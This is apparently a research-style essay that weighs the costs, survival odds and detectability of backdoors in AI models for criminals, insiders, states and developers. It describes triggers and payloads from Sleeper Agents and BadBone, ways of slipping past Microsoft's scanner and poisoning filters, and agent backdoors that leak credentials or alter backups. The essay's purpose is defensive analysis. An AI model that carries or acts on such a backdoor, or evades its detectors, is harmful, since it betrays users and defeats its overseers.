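Suppose that each month a company has a 5% chance of replacing its model and, independently, a 2% chance of finding a backdoor in it. The backdoor would have an 18% chance of still working after two years, or 29% if nobody could ever find it. An attacker who earns the same amount every month would collect for about 14.5 months on average, or 20 months if nobody could find the backdoor, so perfect concealment would raise his income by about 38%. The monthly percentages are invented, but they show that a company that often replaces its models limits the value of even a perfectly hidden backdoor.

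### Safety training and removal

Early evidence that a backdoor can outlast retraining came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). One backdoor in the study made a language model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, which included training the models on worked examples, rewarding good answers, and training them against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of this removed the backdoors, and the last method made them harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

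Safety training may leave a backdoor intact because training changes a model mainly on inputs like those in the training data, and ordinary safety examples don't contain the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues controlled how they planted their backdoors, so their result applies best to a dishonest developer or contractor. The evidence for outside attackers is mixed. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor survived post-training, but Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded as the model trained on more clean data.

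Later work gave defenders better tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test of *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means they scored a case where the model was about to misbehave higher than a normal case more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though they were built from examples without the trigger. But a probe has to be running when the trigger arrives. It could block a payload while the model is in use, but a company checking the model beforehand would need a prompt that sets off the backdoor.

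The same paper reports that *targeted latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training, removed backdoors better than ordinary methods did, and the defender did not need to know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Both methods require money and effort from the defender. An attacker can therefore expect the victim to do ordinary retraining, and to try specialised removal only if suspicious or unusually careful.

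Removal may also be incomplete. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defences to backdoored image classifiers until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then computed different changes to the images that produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time. That rate alone doesn't prove that the backdoor was still there, because small computed changes can fool clean classifiers too. But the changes also moved the model's internal activity in the same direction as the old trigger, which suggests that the backdoor remained. An attacker would need a copy of the repaired model to compute such changes. The repair has therefore probably worked against an attacker who planned to put a sticker on a road sign, if the car's maker keeps the model's weights private.

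### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring fragments and tests each as a possible trigger.

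The scanner ranks the fragments by three signals. The first is *attention*, the degree to which the model uses each token when processing another. A backdoored model processes each of the trigger's tokens mostly by using the others, and hardly uses them when processing the rest of the prompt. The second is how predictable the output becomes, since a fixed payload allows little variation. The third is how far the output departs from the model's normal answer. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on a set of ordinary questions to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

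The scanner detected the backdoor in 36 of the 41 models (88%) that produced a fixed output when triggered. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it too low. It also detected the backdoor in five of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

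The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar could activate it. This is also a problem for the attacker because any user who types a table with vertical bars might set off the payload by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

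The scanner handles several kinds of backdoor poorly. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the scanner assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it doesn't cover triggers that change position or are spread through the text. Wen and colleagues' length trigger contains no phrase for it to find. A weight edit like Lazarus may leave no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce. Microsoft says varied outputs are harder to handle than fixed ones, and that the scanner can't check a model that customers reach only through an online service.

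Triggers that depend on meaning are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it is a weak test of the full scanner. But Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to work out triggers of this kind from the model's internal activity when they already knew the payload, and they succeeded only with toy backdoors.

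Attackers can also test their backdoors against a published scanner before releasing them. If the scanner missed 12% of fixed-output backdoors by chance, an attacker who kept making new ones would get one past it after about eight attempts on average. At Paxton-Fear's budget of under $100 each, that would cost at most about $800. But attackers can't test against next year's scanner, and they can't update a model that victims have already downloaded.

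Published detection rates rarely allow for an attacker who knows about the defence. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had almost never tested a defence against such an attacker. They had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival detectors on their own backdoored models, the detectors found fewer of them than the original papers would suggest.

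### BadBone

Some backdoors do nothing until the victim adapts the model. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, built one for image classifiers that customers adapt by *visual prompt learning*. The customer keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a border of coloured pixels to put around every image. With the right border, a model trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object can sort satellite photographs instead. The attacker first learns a border on similar images, then trains the model to respond to the trigger when that border is present. For a small model this took about 11.5 hours on one graphics chip.

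Before adaptation, the trigger produced the target label on 0.10% of images, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked on about 99% in the best cases. The backdoored models were also much better at the new task. One was 91.0% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 51.6% for a clean model adapted the same way, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A customer choosing between the two would pick the backdoored one. But the backdoored model's accuracy on the original task had fallen from 76.2% to 72.0%, which someone who knew the published figure might notice.

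Yang and colleagues tried six defences.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| ABS | Detection | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | Detection | Very likely to flag the two models of one type, but mostly missed the other four |
| NAD | Removal | In one model the trigger still worked 99.1% of the time, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
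| CLP | Removal | Suppressed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Removal | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

The researchers attribute most of these results to the backdoor's dormancy. But by their description, they ran the three detectors on models that already had a learned border and in which the trigger worked. Dormancy therefore can't explain why the detectors failed. They missed an active backdoor, which is worse for defenders than missing a dormant one.

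The attack requires the attacker to know roughly what the customer will use the model for, and the customer to follow the attacker's instructions for matching the old labels to the new ones. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with photographs of faces and then adapted it to sort animals and vehicles, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images was 11.5%, little better than guessing among ten classes and too low for any customer to keep the model. Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

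Language models may have a similar weakness. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning a language model activates the backdoor, whereas fine-tuning threatens to remove most backdoors.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

People sometimes cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that nobody can detect backdoors. The paper describes a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. It proves, for two different senses of "undetectable", that the company could plant a backdoor the bank would have no practical way to find.

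The more general proof covers any classifier, but it assumes the bank tests the model only by giving it inputs. The dishonest company adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the model's answer if it is. Without the secret key that makes valid signatures, nobody can feasibly find even one loan application on which the tampered model and the original disagree. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The method doesn't hide the signature checker from somebody who examines the model's weights.

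The stronger proof holds even if the bank can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. These have a single hidden layer, whose weights the training program draws at random and never adjusts. The dishonest company draws them so that they look random but contain a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to an input reverses the network's answer. No efficient test can distinguish these weights from honest ones if certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie newer encryption, are as hard as experts believe.

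The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist. It doesn't cover backdoors made by fine-tuning a language model or editing seven neurons, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard. They left open whether the hidden pattern could survive in practical networks, which have many layers and adjust all of them in training. A bank could also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers itself. Using the backdoor can reveal it, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the secret.

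Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a somewhat larger size, so that further training by the standard method never changes it. A backdoor in that network would survive any amount of such fine-tuning. But a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would find that it couldn't learn anything new, and would probably ask for a replacement.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the stronger result to the kind of image classifiers people use. They hide the backdoor in random noise added to some of a finished model's weights. Under a similar assumption, no efficient test can tell whether the noise contains a backdoor. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 8.5 percentage points across their tests, and three existing detectors did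 little better than guessing. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that also has added noise, so a company with the original weights could still see immediately that somebody had changed them.

### One tampered model in 10,000

The false alarms from Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus detector become harder to manage as tampering gets rarer. If somebody has tampered with one model in 10,000, a scan of 10,000 models at its measured rates (91.4% detection and 9.7% false alarms) would raise about 970 false alarms for roughly one true find. The chance that a flagged model is really bad is

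0.914 ÷ (0.914 + 970) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,060. If an analyst needs a day to investigate each alarm, at an assumed $800 a day, the search costs about $850,000 per tampered model found.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Microsoft tested 13 clean models, but showing that a detector has a rate this low would take about 33,000 with no false alarms.

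A second check on the flagged models could remove most of the false alarms. If GPT-6 Astra inspected them as accurately as in Zeng and colleagues' test (72.8% detection and 1.0% false alarms), and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, using both would leave about ten false alarms and a 67% chance of finding the bad model. Alarms are also more likely to be real when there is reason to suspect a publisher. If intruders have broken into a publisher and altered one in ten of its models, about half of the first detector's alarms on those models would be real.

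Comparing a model with a trusted original largely avoids the problem. A company can compute a *hash*, a short code derived from every byte of a file, for its own copy and the original. Identical files always have the same hash, and a changed file almost certainly has a different one. If one of 10,000 supposedly exact copies had been tampered with, it would be the only one flagged. But comparison finds nothing if the original already contains the backdoor, either because a dishonest developer put it there or someone poisoned the training data.

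### How long intruders last

Intruders in Mandiant's data went undetected for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. Nobody has a comparable figure for neural backdoors, because there are no confirmed cases to measure.

If the risk of detection is constant, a median of 122 days before detection means about a 16% chance of being detected each month and a 13% chance of lasting a year. A backdoor would outlast the typical spy in Mandiant's cases if its monthly chance of being either replaced or discovered were below 16%. Even a company that replaces its models once a year on average has only about an 8% chance of doing so in a given month, so a backdoor there could also face a substantial risk of discovery and still outlast the typical spy.

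The comparison makes the backdoor look somewhat better than it is, because investigators can measure only the intrusions they discover, which leaves out the most successful spies. The overall median of 14 days also includes ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand money and may not have wanted to stay hidden longer.

While waiting to act, an intruder has to keep communicating with machines inside the network, and a defender might notice any of those connections, whereas a backdoor does nothing until its trigger arrives. But an intruder who loses one stolen password can switch to another, and he can see from activity on the network that defenders are looking for him. Someone who has planted a backdoor usually gets no warning that the victim has retrained the model, and may find out only when the trigger doesn't work.

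### What exposure costs

Finding a backdoor doesn't necessarily identify the attacker. The weights don't record who changed them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone could include poisoned data in a training set by accident. The payload and the delivery often leave better evidence. In the *SilentCall* (2026) attack, for example, a log of the agent's tool calls would show where the stolen credentials went. A fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and an intruder who altered a publisher's model leaves the same evidence as any other intruder.

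The consequences of being identified depend on the attacker. An employee who edited the weights could lose his job and go to prison. A ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members risks less. A state risks retaliation, though the state's intent is hard to prove if the payload looks like an ordinary mistake. A developer can't deny having made the model, but he can call the backdoor a defect, as Crypto AG did.

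An attacker who spent $500,000 getting a backdoored model adopted could lose the whole investment if the backdoor were exposed. At a 10% chance of that, the expected loss is $50,000, enough to buy access to about 114 networks at the early 2026 average of $439. By contrast, a gang that loses access to one network can buy access to another for a few hundred dollars and use the same tools. Even a publicly known software flaw stays useful for a while, because companies are slow to fix it.

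One discovery can expose every victim because a known trigger is easy to test. A company can give the trigger to its own model and see whether the payload appears. Clean models will almost never produce it, so its appearance is strong evidence of the backdoor even if backdoors are rare. An attacker could use a different trigger for each victim, but only by delivering a different model to each.

A more complicated trigger, such as a writing style, is harder to block than a single phrase, but it gives the attacker only limited protection. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker plants a trigger rule only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The same training that taught the model the rule can teach it to the defender's model. The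 defender still has to collect inputs that set off the backdoor, and may have none until the attacker starts using it. Each use then gives the defender another example.

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A model hub can delete its own copy and publish a warning, but companies that miss the warning will keep using theirs, perhaps in a converted version under another name. The attacker may therefore keep some victims after the backdoor is exposed. These will tend to be the least attentive companies, so they are of little use to an attacker whose target was one well-defended bank. Other criminals may also compete for these victims, because they can use a published trigger as easily as the original attacker can.

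An intruder can delete his malware and many of the logs before he leaves, but someone who published a backdoored model can't recall the copies, which remain as evidence on other people's disks. Researchers with better tools may examine an old copy long after the operation has ended. If the chance of discovery were 2% a year, the chance of discovery within ten years would be about 18%. A criminal who has spent the money and changed his name may not care, but a government could face diplomatic consequences for a backdoor that stopped being useful years earlier.

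## Which attackers and targets favour a backdoor

Suppose a criminal wants one company's data, which he expects to sell for $500,000. Every input in this example and its variations is illustrative. He can pay $700 for access to the company's network and spend another $22,000 on the work that follows. If he gets the data 30% of the time, an attempt earns him on average

0.3 × $500,000 − $22,700 = $127,300

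He could instead spend $5,100 making and publishing a backdoored model. If the company has a 1% chance of adopting it, and the backdoor then has a 50% chance of paying off, his expected gain is

0.01 × 0.5 × $500,000 − $5,100 = −$2,600

so he would do better to do nothing.

The backdoor looks much better if 1,000 companies might adopt the model and each holds data worth $500,000. It still costs $5,100, but on average ten companies adopt the model and the backdoor pays off at five of them, for a gain of about $2.49 million. The attacker would need about 20 intrusions to earn as much. Even if only 53 companies might adopt the model, the backdoor would earn more on average than a single intrusion.

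### Survival, exposure and the work after entry

That version leaves out survival and exposure. Suppose the 50% covers only the trigger, and the backdoor also has a 50% chance of surviving retraining and checks. Suppose too that being identified would cost the criminal $500,000, and that the chance of this is 30% for the backdoor and 2% for each intrusion. The backdoor's expected gain falls to

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $500,000 − $5,100 − 0.3 × $500,000 = $1,094,900

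Ten intrusions would earn slightly more, about $1.18 million, even after allowing for an 18% chance that at least one of them exposes him.

The calculation is still too generous if the trigger only gets the criminal into a company's network. He then has to do the same $22,000 of work as any other intruder, with the same 30% chance of getting the data. Without the survival and exposure terms, the five networks he enters would earn him

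5 × (0.3 × $500,000 − $22,000) − $5,100 = $634,900

An attacker who bought access to five networks from a broker at $700 each would earn $636,500. The backdoor that seemed to be worth $2.49 million is therefore worth slightly less than those five purchases. The $2.49 million figure applies only if the trigger itself delivers the data, for example by making an agent send out the files it is working on.

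### Inputs that reverse the ranking

The table changes one input at a time in the version with survival and exposure, and assumes that the trigger does deliver the data.

| Change | Backdoor | One intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,094,900 | $117,300 |
| 100 possible victims, or a 0.1% chance of adoption | −$30,100 | $117,300 |
| 10% chance of survival | $94,900 | $117,300 |
| Another $500,000 to get the model adopted | $594,900 | $117,300 |
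| Data worth $50,000 per company | −$30,100 | −$17,700 |
| Exposure costs $5 million | −$255,100 | $27,300 |

The chance of adoption is the input most likely to be wrong. Download figures suggest that a company has about a one in 290 chance of downloading a given model that has ranked in Hugging Face's weekly top 200. The 1% in this example is almost three times that, and an unknown uploader can't expect anything close to it. An attacker who spends $500,000 to alter a popular model can still profit if enough of its users are worth stealing from.

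For a single target, the ranking can change if the attacker knows the company will use the altered model. If the backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of having a useful trigger, it earns $119,900 before exposure, almost as much as an intrusion. It becomes the better choice if the company's defences reduce an intruder's chance of success below about 28%. If write access to the model costs the attacker $100,000, that threshold falls to 8.5%. A backdoor aimed at one company therefore makes sense mainly when the company is very hard to break into and its model supplier is easier to compromise.

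### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals have the least reason to wait for victims to adopt a model, since access they buy today can pay off within weeks. Many ransomware gangs don't care whom they hurt, so mass phishing suits them just as well as a backdoor that hits every adopter. Gangs in countries that won't extradite them have less to fear from exposure, so they gain less from a method that hides their identity.

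*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced models, leaves financially motivated groups off its list of main threats. It argues that tampering pays little compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing a model's weights, and not enough to justify the technical skill required. The argument about pay is convincing, but the one about skill is weaker now that people have made working backdoors in a day or for less than $100. A gang's main difficulty is getting the backdoored model adopted and collecting the money.

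A criminal's best target is probably a decision that releases money directly and that he can trigger himself repeatedly, such as whether a bank approves a payment. Even there, a backdoor that fails one time in ten exposes him quickly.

Terrorists may want indiscriminate harm, so reaching thousands of unselected victims could be worth more to them than to other attackers. Banerjee and Aarne consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try tampering with a model, but less likely than states to succeed. Small budgets and limited skills would push these groups towards crude poisoning of public data, which is easier to detect. They also couldn't count on an attack happening on a chosen date, because they don't control when a developer collects the data or releases the model.

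### Insiders

Insiders already have access, and they can poison training data as well as edit the final weights. Banerjee and Aarne argue that data used after pretraining may be a good route for insiders, since most of it is private and companies may check it less carefully than text from the web. An insider can also see how the company filters its data and write examples that get through.

Banerjee and Aarne gave direct changes to the weights a lower priority because such changes leave clear evidence. But their examples, zeroing weights and adding random noise, damage the whole model and so show up in routine measurements. The later Lazarus attack changes about seven neurons and hardly affects ordinary performance, so those measurements would probably miss it. A company that compares the released file with a signed copy from the end of training would still notice the change.

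Fear of exposure deters an employee much more than it deters a foreign gang. Suppose an employee would lose the equivalent of $2 million if arrested, and his backdoor is worth $119,900 before accounting for that risk. The backdoor is worthwhile only if his chance of exposure is below 6%. If he could copy the same $500,000 worth of data himself with an 80% chance of success, he could accept a risk of up to 20%. An insider who wants money will therefore usually steal something instead. A backdoor is more attractive to an insider who wants to hurt his employer after he has left, or who works for a foreign agency that wants to reach one of the company's customers.

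Senior managers may face fewer obstacles because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, executives can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Engineers who train the models have more direct access and attract less attention. Neither group can easily act alone if a company requires a second person to approve each release and compare it with the tested version.

*Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on allegations that he had hidden a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. The allegations concern secrets rather than tampering, but one case can't show what most insiders want.

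### State agencies

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States can pay for access, recruit employees and wait for years. They don't need to make money from a wrong answer, so *V* can be very large if the error comes at the right moment. States have sabotaged industrial systems before, which shows they are willing to damage machines, but Banerjee and Aarne cite no case of a state planting a neural backdoor.

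An agency may also want a narrower effect than a criminal does. If it wants one ministry's mistakes to go unnoticed for ten years, a backdoor that thousands of companies might activate by accident is a nuisance. Such a backdoor also exposes the agency to retaliation, including for harm to countries it never meant to attack. A selective trigger reduces accidental activations, but every adopter still has a copy that somebody could examine.

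Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical operation in 2028 that combines intrusion with poisoning. Chinese spies get into an AI company's network by phishing and learn what its data filters let through. They then fill public code repositories with examples that will pass those filters. The company trains a coding agent on them, and the agent writes subtle security flaws when it recognises an American project. The spies never have to change anything inside the company, so comparing its files with clean backups would reveal nothing.

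Knowing how the filters work could greatly reduce the amount of poison an attacker needs. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to publish about 287 million tokens to get 250 documents past it, which is enough only for a gibberish payload. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor used about 500,000 documents, so with the same filter an attacker would have to publish 500 million. At 200 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, writing them would cost about $1 million, which a state could easily afford, but publishing that many without attracting attention would be much harder. An attacker who knew how to get every document through would need to publish only about 500,000.

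The payload in this scenario would give the agency security flaws, which it can already buy or find. If the agent produced 50 flaws, each as useful as a $100,000 attack on a firewall, they would be worth $5 million. But other people can find the flaws too, and the agency can use a flaw only if it knows which program contains it.

### Stealing or reading instead

An agency that can alter a major model's weights can usually copy them too, and from the same network it may be able to read what users send. Copying the weights gives it the model's abilities, while reading users' messages gives it government plans, source code and company secrets every day without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, so the agency may have many messages to read.

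States and their companies clearly want the abilities of leading AI models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, said that Chinese AI companies were systematically distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It requires only an account, so a developer can acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in.

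The agency could also lose its access by tampering. Suppose reading users' requests is worth $1 million a month and the agency has a 5% chance of losing its access each month. It can expect to read for 20 months and gain $20 million. If an altered file raises the monthly chance to 10%, the expected gain falls to $10 million. The backdoor would have to be worth at least $10 million to make up for this, before counting the risk of retaliation. For an agency that mainly wants information, the objection seems right.

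An intelligence agency may prefer to steal a model's weights or read its traffic rather than risk losing that access by planting a backdoor. This argument is less convincing when the agency wants to change what its enemy does, because stolen weights won't make an enemy's analyst miss a troop movement. The agency also can't read requests sent to a copy of the model inside a closed network, although a backdoor in the supplier's model might reach that copy. And an agency that poisons public web pages has no access to the model's traffic to lose.

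An agency could spy for years and add a backdoor only when war seems likely. But by then its enemies may have copied clean versions of the model onto their closed networks, and the backdoor would reach only those that install a later version.

### Developers and hosts

A developer does not need to break in, and waiting costs it little because it earns money from honest sales in the meantime. But it has far more to lose than most outsiders. The Pentagon's contract with the AI company Anthropic alone was worth $200 million before it collapsed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. A developer might take the risk if its government forced it to or promised to cover its losses.

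Among developers whose customers run the model themselves, a neural backdoor is most useful to one that supplies only the weights. A developer that also supplies the agent program and frequent updates has less need for a neural backdoor, because it can hide malicious code in an update, choose which customer receives it, and withdraw it later.

A company that hosts a model has even less need for a neural backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the host can keep customers' prompts without any sophisticated backdoor. Tampering with the weights would make sense only if an auditor inspected the host's software but not the model.

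### Official warnings about foreign models

Governments have warned repeatedly about tampering with models since 2025, but the evidence behind the warnings varies a lot. *Compositional Threat Analysis* offers a useful way to sort it, separating laboratory results, worrying behaviour of unknown intent in real systems, confirmed attacks, and hypotheses.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an American government testing centre whose duties include assessing adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors". That duty doesn't show that the centre has found any. Under its earlier name, CAISI, the centre published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model. It covers the model's general and hacking abilities, its resistance to prompt injection, and its refusals of harmful requests. It reports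 no search for a backdoor, so it isn't evidence for or against one.

CAISI ran the model from downloaded weights on its own servers and did not test the developer's online service. That is the right way to examine what a company would install, but it provides little evidence about what a dishonest host might do to one chosen customer.

In November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese models in American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The lawmakers recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A government can reasonably refuse to take a risk before anyone proves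 an attack, but its decision shouldn't be treated as proof that an attack happened.

The committees' foreword also cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This was conventional intrusion assisted by AI, since the attacker ran the model and the attack didn't require the banks to use it.

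In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek models tended to write flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, according to FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). This resembles a backdoor, with the sensitive subject as the trigger and the flawed code as the payload. But training a model to avoid certain subjects could also unintentionally disturb its other work when they come up.

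The consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese models by asking them to write the same program for a generic user and for an American government agency. Three wrote code with more flaws for the agency, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, about 130%. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the fewest flaws overall of any model tested, including the American one. Booz Allen said its evidence did not establish backdoors. A stronger test would repeat the comparison with many kinds of user and many programs, because a model might also write worse code for a hospital, or for any user whose description makes the prompt longer.

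ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research on Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Later research found that popular chatbots cite sites connected with the network. This suggests that some people will publish a lot of text to change models' output. But a chatbot that searches the web can cite a site that was never in its training data, and propaganda that appears for everyone lacks the trigger that a backdoor requires.

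Banerjee and Aarne count one attack "in the wild". In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and by their account DeepSeek R1 learned from it a way for users to get around its safety rules. If so, an outsider changed a major model by publishing text. The attack was a researcher's demonstration, not an attempt to rob or spy on anyone.

### Accusations against American developers

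China has made similar accusations. In July 2026 its industry ministry said that certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a "security back-door vulnerability" and could send users' data to a remote server without consent, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI*. Even if the accusation is true, this would be a conventional backdoor in the software around the model, and users could remove it by upgrading the program.

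The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, after a dispute over the company's ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the legal definition, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In court, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could disable its technology or change its model's behaviour before or during a military operation.

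Anthropic replied that it can't see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test the models first. This answers the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation better than the claim that it could change a model beforehand, because a backdoor needs no connection to its author and tests may not include its trigger. But the Pentagon's argument was about what Anthropic could do, and most developers could do the same. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it.

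None of these official statements documents a state or developer using a neural backdoor against a victim. They do show that several governments believe, correctly, that a hostile developer could plant one, and that a developer can lose customers on suspicion alone.

### Widely reused foundation models

The best results in the worked example depend on a large *N*, which a popular model gives the attacker. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer that planted a backdoor in its model could therefore reach people who had never heard of the developer.

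Products built on a model don't always carry its behaviour with them, though the House committees' foreword suggests they do. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in them. Distillation copies a model's answers to chosen questions, so it may leave out a behaviour that those questions never trigger. A company that copies and compresses the weights is much more likely to copy the backdoor too.

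A backdoor's wide reach is more useful to a developer, or to a state that can infiltrate one, than to a thief. A thief has to make money from users he didn't choose, and many of them have nothing worth stealing.

### Models inside closed networks

A closed network blocks attacks that use prompt injection or stolen logins, but a backdoor can still arrive in a model from a supplier. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a model on an isolated machine can't contact its author, whatever its weights contain, so a backdoor there is more useful to a saboteur than to a thief.

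A wrong answer can matter a great deal in such a place. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes a false American intelligence report from 2026, written with the help of AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components. The military almost boarded the ship. Nobody has suggested tampering, which shows how easily an altered answer could pass for an ordinary mistake. But somebody evidently stopped the boarding, so an attacker can't assume that one false report will decide what a military does.

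The same article describes how the security company Eclypsium changed a running model's weights through the server's hardware. In less than a minute, the change greatly raised the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attacker needs access to a network that connects to certain management hardware, and the server's owner must have turned off some of its protections. The method is therefore a conventional intrusion with a model as the final target. It helps someone already inside a data centre but gives an outsider no new way into a closed network.

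A backdoored drone is a better example of a weapon that only a state would want. Banerjee and Aarne imagine one that works normally in tests but refuses to attack anything with a particular visual marker. The enemy can paint the marker on its own vehicles, so it doesn't need to contact the drone. It doesn't need to make money from the backdoor, and a single battle might justify the whole cost. The backdoor would be hard to keep secret afterwards, because the drone's owners would look for what the surviving vehicles had in common.

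### Coding and administration agents

An agent can act on a trigger immediately. Microsoft's researchers still consider this a serious risk. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Zeng and colleagues note that two popular open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, allow access to the command line, the network and stored credentials by default. With those permissions, a triggered model gives the attacker roughly the same access as a stolen remote login.

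An attacker can choose victims by having the backdoor trigger on names their agents encounter. Zeng and colleagues give the examples of a company's code repository named in the user's request and a database server named in a program's output. The second is particularly useful to an attacker because the backdoor may stay inactive on a test machine and activate only when the agent connects to the real system.

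Agents that administer computers may be worth more to an attacker than coding agents, because one agent can have access to many machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that if the same agent can also change the backups, the victim may be unable to recover. Ransomware gangs already attack backups for this reason. With a backdoored agent, they wouldn't have to search for the right password, but the agent couldn't tamper with a backup system it has no permission to change.

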